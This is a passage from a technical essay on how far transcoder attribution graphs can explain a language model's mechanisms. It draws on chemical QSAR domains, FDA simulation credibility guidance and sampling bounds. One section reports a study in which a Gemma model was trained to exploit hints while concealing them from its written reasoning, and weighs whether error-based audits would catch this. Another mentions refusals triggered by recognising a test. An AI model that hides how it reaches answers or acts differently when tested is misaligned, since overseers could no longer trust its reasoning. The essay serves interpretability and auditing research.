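The guarantee is much harder to obtain for a language model, because there is no equation that a correct output must satisfy. The only way to find the error on a new prompt is therefore to run the original model, which already gives the output. To bound the error without running that model, an analyst would need to know how large the transcoder's errors could be at each layer and how much later layers could amplify them. If each of 17 later layers could at most double an error, the bound would be about 131,000 times the first error, which is too loose to be useful.

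The heat problem is also easier because its input is a single number, the position of the boundary, and the temperatures change smoothly with it. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{40}$ possible eight-token prompts, and adding the word "not" to a prompt can reverse the correct answer.

Even a tight bound would limit only the error in the surrogate's output. A surrogate that adds up stored solutions may predict the temperature of a piece of metal to several decimal places, but the metal doesn't conduct heat that way. A similar bound for a transcoder would help a reviewer predict what the model does, but wouldn't show that the model takes the steps in the graph.

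### Stating which cases a model covers

Chemists can rarely guarantee a prediction, so they say where they expect it to be reliable. Regulators often have to judge chemicals that nobody has tested, and they can estimate a chemical's toxicity from its structure with a quantitative structure–activity relationship, or QSAR. In 2004, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, or OECD (2004), agreed on five things that should accompany a QSAR model used in regulation:

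- a defined endpoint, meaning the effect that the model predicts
- an unambiguous algorithm
- a defined domain of applicability
- measures of how well the model fits its data and predicts new cases
- a mechanistic interpretation, if possible

OECD guidance from 2007 explains the applicability domain with a simple model of alcohols. Suppose researchers know the narcotic effects of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, and find that the effect rises in a straight line with molecular weight. They can use the line for pentanol, which has the same kind of structure and a weight between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is lighter than any alcohol they tested and octanol is heavier, so both are outside the domain.

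Most models use several properties, which makes the boundary harder to draw. The simplest method accepts any chemical whose properties all fall within the ranges in the training data, but this can include combinations of properties that nobody has tested. Other methods measure a chemical's distance from the centre of the training data or estimate how densely the data cover the area around it. One model of toxicity to fish used 86 training chemicals and issued a warning if a measure of distance exceeded 0.07. Two of the eight chemicals in its test set exceeded that limit.

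A chemical inside the boundary can still act by a different mechanism. Simple carbon chains harm fish by the same mechanism with or without an added halogen atom, and so do esters. But an ester with a halogen next to its carbonyl group is far more toxic, because that arrangement reacts with large molecules in the body. A model trained on halogenated chains and esters separately would miss the effect of combining them.

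The domain also depends on the endpoint. Phenols and anilines harm fish in the same way, so one model can cover both. Aromatic amines, the group that includes anilines, can often cause mutations, whereas phenols don't, so a single model of mutation may not be able to cover both.

Experience led regulators to check individual predictions as well as models. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) states that even a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions. Under the framework, assessors check that each prediction is reliable and suits its regulatory purpose, that the input is correct, and that the substance is within the model's domain. The framework singles out predictions that a chemical has no effect. A model that predicts harm from molecular fragments may predict no effect only because its training data didn't cover the harmful fragment. Similarly, an attribution graph may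 have no feature for recognising a test because the surrogate model failed to capture it, even if the original model does recognise the test.

Transcoder developers could adopt much of this by stating which languages, prompt lengths and kinds of text they tested, what error they found in each, and which claims they consider that error acceptable for. A transcoder might be good enough to trace how a model recalls a capital city but not how it decides to refuse a request, just as a QSAR model might be valid for predicting whether a chemical is toxic to fish but not whether it causes mutations.

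Analysts can also check a prompt more directly than chemists can check a chemical, by measuring the transcoder's error on that prompt. Chemists judge by similarity because testing the chemical itself would be slow and expensive. A small error still isn't sufficient, because a prompt may combine familiar words in a way that makes the original model use another mechanism, as with the halogenated esters.

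### Matching the evidence to the use

Engineers who simulate medical devices decide how much evidence they need based on what will depend on the answer. In the United States, they can follow V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. According to *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, the standard's central principle is that a model needs more credibility when using it carries more risk.

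The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on the standard in guidance it issued in November 2023. The FDA webinar on that guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), explains the first steps. A manufacturer begins with a precise question about the real world, such as whether a metal implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The manufacturer then states the context of use, which covers what the simulation will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be.

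These determine the model risk, which has two parts. Model influence is how much the decision relies on the simulation compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how badly a wrong decision could harm someone. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* shows how model influence can vary for similar simulations. In one case, a manufacturer changes the design of a plate and relies on simulation alone to show that the new plate is strong enough. In another, the manufacturer also tests the new plates physically, and the regulator relies mainly on those tests. The simulation has much more influence in the first case, so it needs stronger support.

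The manufacturer then sets a goal for each kind of evidence. For example, it might check the simulation against one physical sample, several, or enough for statistical analysis. A medium risk could justify using several. The FDA recommends that manufacturers explain in advance why the planned evidence would be adequate, and reassess whether it is adequate once they have the results.

This approach suits attribution graphs because it needs no equations. If a researcher uses a graph to choose which features to suppress in an experiment, a mistake wastes some time and the experiment will probably reveal it. If a reviewer approves a model for release mainly because a graph shows a harmless reason for its refusals, the graph heavily influences the decision and a mistake could hurt many people. A graph could be adequate for choosing features to suppress but far from adequate for approving a release.

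The FDA also separates calibration, in which engineers adjust a model to fit data, from validation, in which they test it against independent data. The exact match between a local replacement model and the original belongs with calibration, because it holds by construction. Interventions in the original model are closer to validation, but they also have to be relevant to the intended use. *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists this relevance as a separate factor in V&V 40. For example, the effect of suppressing a refusal feature on one scrambled request may be weak evidence of its effect on polite requests.

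The engineers' task is easier because they can often identify a worst case, such as the heaviest load an implant will bear, whereas nobody knows how to identify the worst prompt. Engineers can also rely on physical laws that hold for loads between the ones they test. The FDA's guidance covers only models based on such laws and excludes those that consist purely of machine learning. A developer could use its procedure for matching evidence to risk, but would have to work out what evidence is enough.

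### The dispute over explaining one model with another

In machine learning, researchers have long argued about whether a surrogate can explain a model at all. One well-known surrogate method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. To explain one prediction, LIME creates many variations of the input (for text, usually by leaving out some of the words) and runs the original model on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few input properties, with variations close to the original input counting more.

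For the one-number layer from earlier, $\text{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x-2)$, LIME could find the correct slope at $x = 3$, which the transcoder got wrong. LIME fits how the output changes near the input, so a straight line fitted to the layer's outputs between 2.5 and 3.5 would have the true slope of 1.5.

However, the result depends on what counts as near. With equally weighted samples from 1 to 5, the fitted slope would be about 1.42. The neighbourhood of a prompt is even less clear, since deleting words often produces text that nobody would write. LIME also treats the model as a single step from input to output, so it could show that "Jordan" matters to the answer "basketball", but not which features carry the information in between.

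Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the whole approach. She argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and if people can't tell which explanations are wrong, they can't trust any of them.

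Rudin considers a second problem more important. An explanation can predict a model's outputs well while using different information from the model. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model could attribute to race an effect that comes from a curved relationship with age. She would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

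The first argument is less damaging to attribution graphs than the second. A partial explanation, such as the last-digit path for 36 + 59, can still be true, just as a map can show a road correctly without showing every house. Researchers can also run both models on a given prompt to check whether the outputs agree, so they needn't distrust every case because of an unknown 10%. They can't so easily check whether the two models take the same steps, which is the COMPAS problem.

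Transcoder users are in a better position than ProPublica was. They can match the original model's activity at every MLP layer instead of only its final scores, and they can test supposed causes by intervention. These advantages rule out many false explanations, though not all, as the Boolean network showed.

Rudin also criticises researchers for showing explanations only for the correct answer. In one of her examples, highlighted areas of a photograph are supposed to explain why a classifier labels it a Siberian husky, but the areas highlighted for "transverse flute" look almost the same. The highlighting therefore doesn't explain why the classifier chose one label over the other. Analysts can check an attribution graph the same way by tracing "football" as well as "basketball". If both answers had the same paths with similar weights, the graph would not explain why the model ranked one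 above the other.

Her solution is to use models that people can understand directly. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. But her claim that simple models usually match complex ones is mainly about structured data with meaningful categories, such as criminal records. No known short list of rules can write code or translate a poem, so a reviewer can't replace a language model with one. Training language models to be sparser may make their units easier to read, which would reduce how much a reviewer has to rely on a surrogate.

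## Extending a circuit to inputs nobody has traced

An attribution graph's error terms and attention patterns come from a single prompt, so the graph alone can't support a claim about other prompts. Suppose an analyst has traced "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and wants to claim that the model recalls other athletes' sports in the same way. The analyst could look for the mechanism in the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. Alternatively, they could test the claim on a sample of other athletes, or try to prove that the transcoder's errors are too small to matter for any athlete.

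### Weights that apply to every prompt

Of the routes by which one feature can affect another, only the one along the residual stream has a fixed strength, which is then multiplied by the earlier feature's activity. Ameisen and colleagues call the fixed part of this route a virtual weight. For a source feature $s$ and a later target feature $t$, it is

$$V_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \leq \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

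This is the earlier formula for an edge without the activity $a_s$ and the routes through attention.

Virtual weights can be large between unrelated features. A transcoder has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so many of their directions overlap. When a feature reads along its own direction, it also picks up any active feature that overlaps with it, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls interference. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game, and many connected it to features with no clear connection to games.

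They also checked how often the model uses such weights by sampling 1,000 features and recording which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. The researchers call this only suggestive, because the sample may have missed the few tokens on which those weights matter.

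To filter out interference, they multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

$$V_{s \to t}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{s \to t}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. An example with invented numbers shows what the correction does to three inputs of the game feature:

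| Source feature | Virtual weight | Co-activation factor | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| words about sport | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| unrelated, never active with the target | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| always keeps the target off | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The correction removes the unrelated feature, as intended, but it also removes the feature that keeps the target off. It has another weakness. Ameisen and colleagues found that some connections with tiny virtual weights had large corrected weights. In those cases, the ranking mostly reflects which features occur together rather than how the transcoder connects them.

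The correction also depends on the text in the sample. An unusual prompt could activate two features that were never active together in the sample, and the weight between them would then take effect. Corrected weights therefore describe typical behaviour on similar text, and someone looking for unexpected behaviour may need the connections that the correction removes.

### Ten thousand sums

Reading weights works best for addition, because researchers can list every input they want to make a claim about. Ameisen and colleagues studied all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten sums. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense, and they showed that the last-digit path in the graph for 36 + 59 was one case of a more general pattern. For example, features for saying a number ending in 5 received input from the lookup features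 for 7 + 8 as well as those for 6 + 9.

They also give an argument, which needs no sampling, for why the transcoder has lookup features at all. If a feature reads two numbers directly, its pre-activation $h$ is one contribution from the first number plus one from the second (and possibly a constant). It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because both sides add up the same four contributions. If the feature passes its threshold for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is more than twice the threshold, so the feature must also pass it for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, and the transcoder needs an intermediate one.

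There is less evidence that the original model uses these connections. Virtual weights leave out attention, which the model needs to bring the two numbers together, and the interventions described earlier tested only the sum 36 + 59. The results also don't cover three-digit numbers or sums written in words.

Refusals have no such list of inputs. The team found that features for specific kinds of harm feed the more general "harmful request" features across prompts, but most connections outside addition were hard to interpret.

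### Interference in a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined interference in a model small enough to measure much more thoroughly. It has one layer, about 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and computed all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

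One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest weight from "IN" directly to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. This example doesn't depend on a transcoder, because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens.

The researchers gave weights two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the output probabilities:

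$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}_p(\mathbf{a})\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ lists the weight's contributions to the score of every possible next token, and $\text{Var}_p$ is their variance when each token counts in proportion to its probability. A weight that promotes only an implausible token therefore has almost no effectiveness. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when researchers remove the weight, so it is negative for harmful weights.

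The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place. Across the model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but of the moderately effective ones, some were helpful and some harmful.

A second example shows how raw weights can mislead someone trying to explain when a feature is active. The feature is strongly active only on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. The feature detects code through attention, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it inactive on those tokens.

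The researchers then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss on new text:

| Virtual weights kept | Approximate number | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Even the smallest of these versions has 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. About 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but finding them would take a lot of computation even in this tiny model. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference won't produce a readable account of the whole model without a better choice of units.

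A small average increase in loss can also hide large effects on rare inputs. If pruning raised the loss by 10 nats on one token in a thousand and changed nothing else, the average increase would be only 0.01 nats. The pruned version would describe the original model well on ordinary text but very poorly on those rare tokens.

Developers could instead train models whose weights are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models whose weights are mostly zero. Their circuits hold across inputs and are often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. These models are so expensive to train and run that the method is unlikely to produce frontier models directly. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication in which the small, readable circuits could be unfaithful to what the model computes.

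### What a random sample can establish

Testing more prompts avoids the problem of interpreting weights, but the analyst first has to decide what counts as a failure. For the athletes, a prompt might count as a failure if suppressing the features for the athlete's name doesn't lower the correct sport's score by at least half the amount the graph implies.

If a share $p$ of all prompts would fail, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. As in the calculation for planted mechanisms, the 95% bound is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

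$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 3,000 prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. One failure would raise it to about 0.16%. For a service that handles a million such prompts a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million prompts without a failure.

The prompts have to be independent. If an analyst makes 3,000 prompts by filling names into 30 templates, and prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, the sample is closer to 30 independent prompts than to 3,000, and the bound would be about 10%.

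The bound also holds only for the distribution from which the analyst drew the prompts. Suppose one request in 10,000 disguises its meaning with scrambled spelling. A random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing no such request, so the mechanism could fail on every such request without the test revealing it. Attackers make this worse because they can send these rare requests as often as they like. A reviewer concerned about scrambled requests should test them separately. If the mechanism failed on none of 300 scrambled requests, the bound for that group would be 1%.

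To show that one circuit covers the whole class, the analyst should decide in advance which features to use on every prompt, or set a rule for choosing them that doesn't depend on the result. If the analyst instead draws a new graph for each athlete and picks whichever features look suitable, success shows only that some similar mechanism exists each time. Features specific to one athlete will differ, but those for basketball should recur among basketball players.

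A mechanism may be general even if the graphs differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) questions the common assumption that circuits with different structures implement different mechanisms. For example, two graphs could contain different features for the same concept. Comparing the effects of interventions is therefore a better test than counting shared nodes.

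### When narrow tests mislead

A simplified model can match the original closely on familiar inputs but diverge on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, before researchers used transcoders to trace circuits. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, then simplified the information that one attention layer uses to compute its attention weights.

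Reducing this information from 32 dimensions to four barely changed the predictions on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original model remained almost perfect but the simplified one often gave different answers, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated the original. A different simplification, which made each position attend to only one other, did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than those in the training set. Since a simplified model can do worse or better than the original, an analyst can't correct for the difference with a fixed margin.

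Models trained on Java code showed a similar problem. When a model had to repeat a word from earlier in a function, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and as little as 61% on other programming languages. But agreement was not clearly lower on Java code with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar input doesn't always reduce it.

Narrow tests can also give a false picture of a component of the original model. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduced a tool for studying attention heads on a broad range of text. Earlier work had identified a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps measure the width of a line of text. On broader data, the same head also connects the parts of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776".

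When the researchers tried every year from 1000 to 1999, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although the examples had suggested that this last behaviour covered the whole range. The 13 exceptions are 1.3% of the range, so a test of 50 randomly chosen years would have had about an even chance of missing them all. But the years from 1987 to 1999 are probably among the most common in modern text, so the failure rate in use could be much higher than 1.3%.

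Luger and colleagues tested another head on 185 sentences they had written. Each sentence listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. In ordinary text the pattern was much harder to see, and some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places. The researchers think they have isolated part of what the head does.

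Broader data can also extend an earlier finding. The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions turned out to also help the model repeat content it has marked as relevant, a more general role that seems related. The narrow description of this head was correct for multiple-choice questions but incomplete.

### Predicting reasoning errors from graphs

The overall shape of a graph might have a consistent meaning even if individual features differ from prompt to prompt. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested whether this shape reveals mistakes in reasoning. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems in written steps and drew a graph for each step. A classifier predicted whether each step was wrong from properties of its graph, such as the number of active features, their influence and the density of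 connections.

The table reports AUROC, the chance that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50%. The word problems come from GSM8K, a set of school math questions.

| Tested on | Best method without graphs | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task | Trained on all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 58.8% | 75.9% | 61.6% (arithmetic), 45.8% (word problems) | 65.2% |
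| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 69.6% (logic), 55.1% (word problems) | 90.5% |
| Word problems | 62.6% | 70.2% | 57.0% (arithmetic), 44.4% (logic) | 70.6% |

Graphs clearly contain useful information about errors, but the patterns mostly don't carry over between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on word problems than a simple score based on the model's output, even though word problems involve arithmetic. Training on all three tasks restored most of the accuracy, but those classifiers had seen examples of the task they were tested on. This result supports collecting varied training data more than trusting a classifier on a new kind of problem.

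Even on familiar tasks, the classifier would have to flag 37% of correct arithmetic steps and 80% of correct steps in word problems to catch 95% of wrong steps.

In one case, Zhao and colleagues used a graph to correct an error. The model was working out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied too early. When they switched off a highly active multiplication feature, the model gave the right answer, 147. This is good evidence about this one mistake, and they don't present it as a general fix.

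A detector with a related purpose seems to transfer much better. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) reports that its method kept 88 to 90% of its performance when moved between four datasets without retraining. Such percentages overstate transfer, because random guessing still scores 50%. By the same measure, Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic classifier kept 81% of the within-task score on word problems, where guessing would have kept 71%. The four datasets also belong to one benchmark, so they may differ less than logic and word problems do.

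### Bounding the worst case

A mathematical bound could cover inputs that no sample contains. We can derive one for any prompt $x$ by replacing the original model's MLP layers with the transcoder one at a time, starting from the last. When we replace layer $\ell$, all the earlier layers are still the original's, so the change at that layer is the ordinary reconstruction error, $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\ell}(x)$, with the errors at all token positions joined into one vector.

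Suppose the later layers can turn a change of length $e$ at layer $\ell$ into a change of at most $G_\ell\,e$ in the output. $G_\ell$ is the downstream gain. The total change can't exceed the sum of the changes from the separate replacements, so

$$\left|\,\text{original}(x) - \text{replacement}(x)\,\right| \;\leq\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} G_\ell\,\left\|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\ell}(x)\right\|$$

Let the output be the margin between "basketball" and "football", measured in logits (the scores a model gives tokens before it converts them to probabilities). Suppose there are 18 MLP layers, each with an error of at most 0.5 and a gain of 1. The bound is

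$$18 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 9$$

If "basketball" leads by 2 logits in the original model, its margin in the replacement model could be anywhere from −7 to 11, so the bound doesn't establish which sport the replacement model would output. The average error would have to be below about 0.11 to guarantee that both models output the same sport.

These assumptions are generous. A gain of 1 means that later layers never amplify an error, which is not guaranteed in real networks. To cover a class of prompts, the analyst would also need to know the largest possible error over the class, which may be larger than any error in a sample.

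Actual differences are often much smaller than the bound, since errors partly cancel and seldom point in the most damaging direction. If each of the 18 errors moved the margin up or down by 0.5 at random, the typical total would be $0.5\sqrt{18}$, or about 2.1. Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLP layers of an image generator with transcoders, added no errors back, and generated images for 512 prompts. Small errors could have built up over the layers and the four steps of image generation, but the images kept their overall composition and differed mainly in fine details. This result is encouraging for typical prompts but doesn't establish how large the differences could be in the worst case.

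Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed a rigorous version of this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 tiny models, each with one attention layer and no MLP layers, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only $64^4$ possible inputs, about 17 million, so researchers can check every one. They aimed to guarantee a model's accuracy with much less computation than that by using an explanation of how the model works.

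In these models, larger numbers attract more attention, and the attention head copies the number it attends to. A proof can use this explanation for the parts of the model it covers. For the rest, the researchers assume the values that would reduce accuracy most.

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the model's main parts separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
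| Use the explanation in more detail | 70.2% | 2 million |

Proving the 95.3% guarantee takes about four million times less computation than checking every input, so an explanation can replace a lot of testing. The shortest proofs lose accuracy because they rely more on approximations. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of several matrices separately, each error was small, but the errors could combine in the worst case to make the guarantee worthless. They suspect that such errors often cancel in practice for reasons that have no short explanation, and suggest estimating typical behaviour instead. An analyst who bounds error nodes faces the same difficulty in a far larger model.

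### Large errors as a warning

Reconstruction errors may help an analyst decide when to stop relying on a circuit. The analyst could measure the errors on test prompts from a stated class and record the level that only 1% of those prompts exceed. If a new prompt's error is above that level, the analyst would run a new trace on that prompt or withhold the claim that the circuit applies to it. This would give the circuit a simple applicability domain, meaning a defined range of inputs to which the analyst would apply it.

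In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar tried something similar on a model that had changed since its transcoders were trained. They used reinforcement learning to make Gemma 3 1B exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without acknowledging them. The model got 98% of questions right with hints and 38% without, and its written reasoning never mentioned the hints. Singhal and Kumar then applied cross-layer transcoders trained on the original Gemma to see where the transcoders failed.

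The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23, which suggests that training had added new computation there. Two features were also active on every test prompt, though they had never been active in the original model. An auditor could get this information without training new transcoders.

But the hint-specific part of the signal was about a tenth of the total change. The rest could come from harmless effects of training, such as a new answer format, and the old transcoders couldn't separate these effects from the hint-specific part. An alarm based on total error would therefore have detected that the model had changed, but not that it was hiding its use of hints.

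The researchers also report a correlation of 0.971 between the changes in error with correct hints and those with wrong hints, and say this proves that the model conceals hints regardless of their content. The correlation is weaker evidence than they claim, because a new answer format shared by both conditions could also produce it.

Once developers detect new computation in a model, they need a substitute that includes it. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes small transcoders that learn only the difference between a base model and a version trained to reason. The base model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's on 39.2% of tokens, but on only 13.6% with the sparsest adapter. An analyst could then study the learned differences instead of a large, uninterpreted error.

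A small error is much weaker evidence that a circuit still applies. Suppose the transcoder has good features for harmful requests and for signs of a test, and the model refuses one request because it is harmful and another because it looks like a test. The error may be small on both prompts even though the mechanisms are different, because it measures only how accurately the transcoder reconstructs the MLP outputs. A small error also doesn't rule out a change in what the model attends to, or wrong derivatives like those in Olah's absolute-value example.

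Barez and colleagues suggest training a substitute to be a causal abstraction of the original model, meaning a simpler model in which interventions have corresponding effects. If this worked, a low training loss would be better evidence about mechanism than a low reconstruction error, but only for the inputs and interventions that the training covered.

### Conditions for a general claim

An analyst can reasonably claim that a circuit explains a class of inputs, rather than one prompt, under these conditions:

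- The analyst defines the class before testing, clearly enough that another person could decide whether a prompt belongs to it.
- The test prompts are a random sample from the class or cover all of it, and the analyst tests rare but important kinds separately.
- The analyst fixes the features, the intervention and the definition of a failure in advance, and repeats the intervention with attention free to change.
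- The claim includes the number of prompts, the number of failures and the resulting upper bound.
- Any new prompt has errors within the range seen in testing, and the attention heads that the circuit relies on attend to the same kinds of words as before.
- The model hasn't changed since the tests.

For the Michael Jordan circuit, the analyst might take a list of 5,000 professional athletes whose sport the model names correctly, draw 300 at random, and put each name into the same English sentence. If the intervention worked for all 300, the analyst could say with 95% confidence that it would fail for fewer than 1% of the athletes on the list. The claim wouldn't cover the same sentence in Spanish or athletes whose sport the model gets wrong.

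For refusals, a reviewer could sample harmful requests that users sent last month. The results would support a claim about similar requests next month, as long as people don't change how they ask. People trying to get around the refusals will change how they ask, so the reviewer would also need skilled attackers to search for failures. If the attackers found none, the reviewer could report how hard they had tried, but couldn't calculate a failure rate from that.
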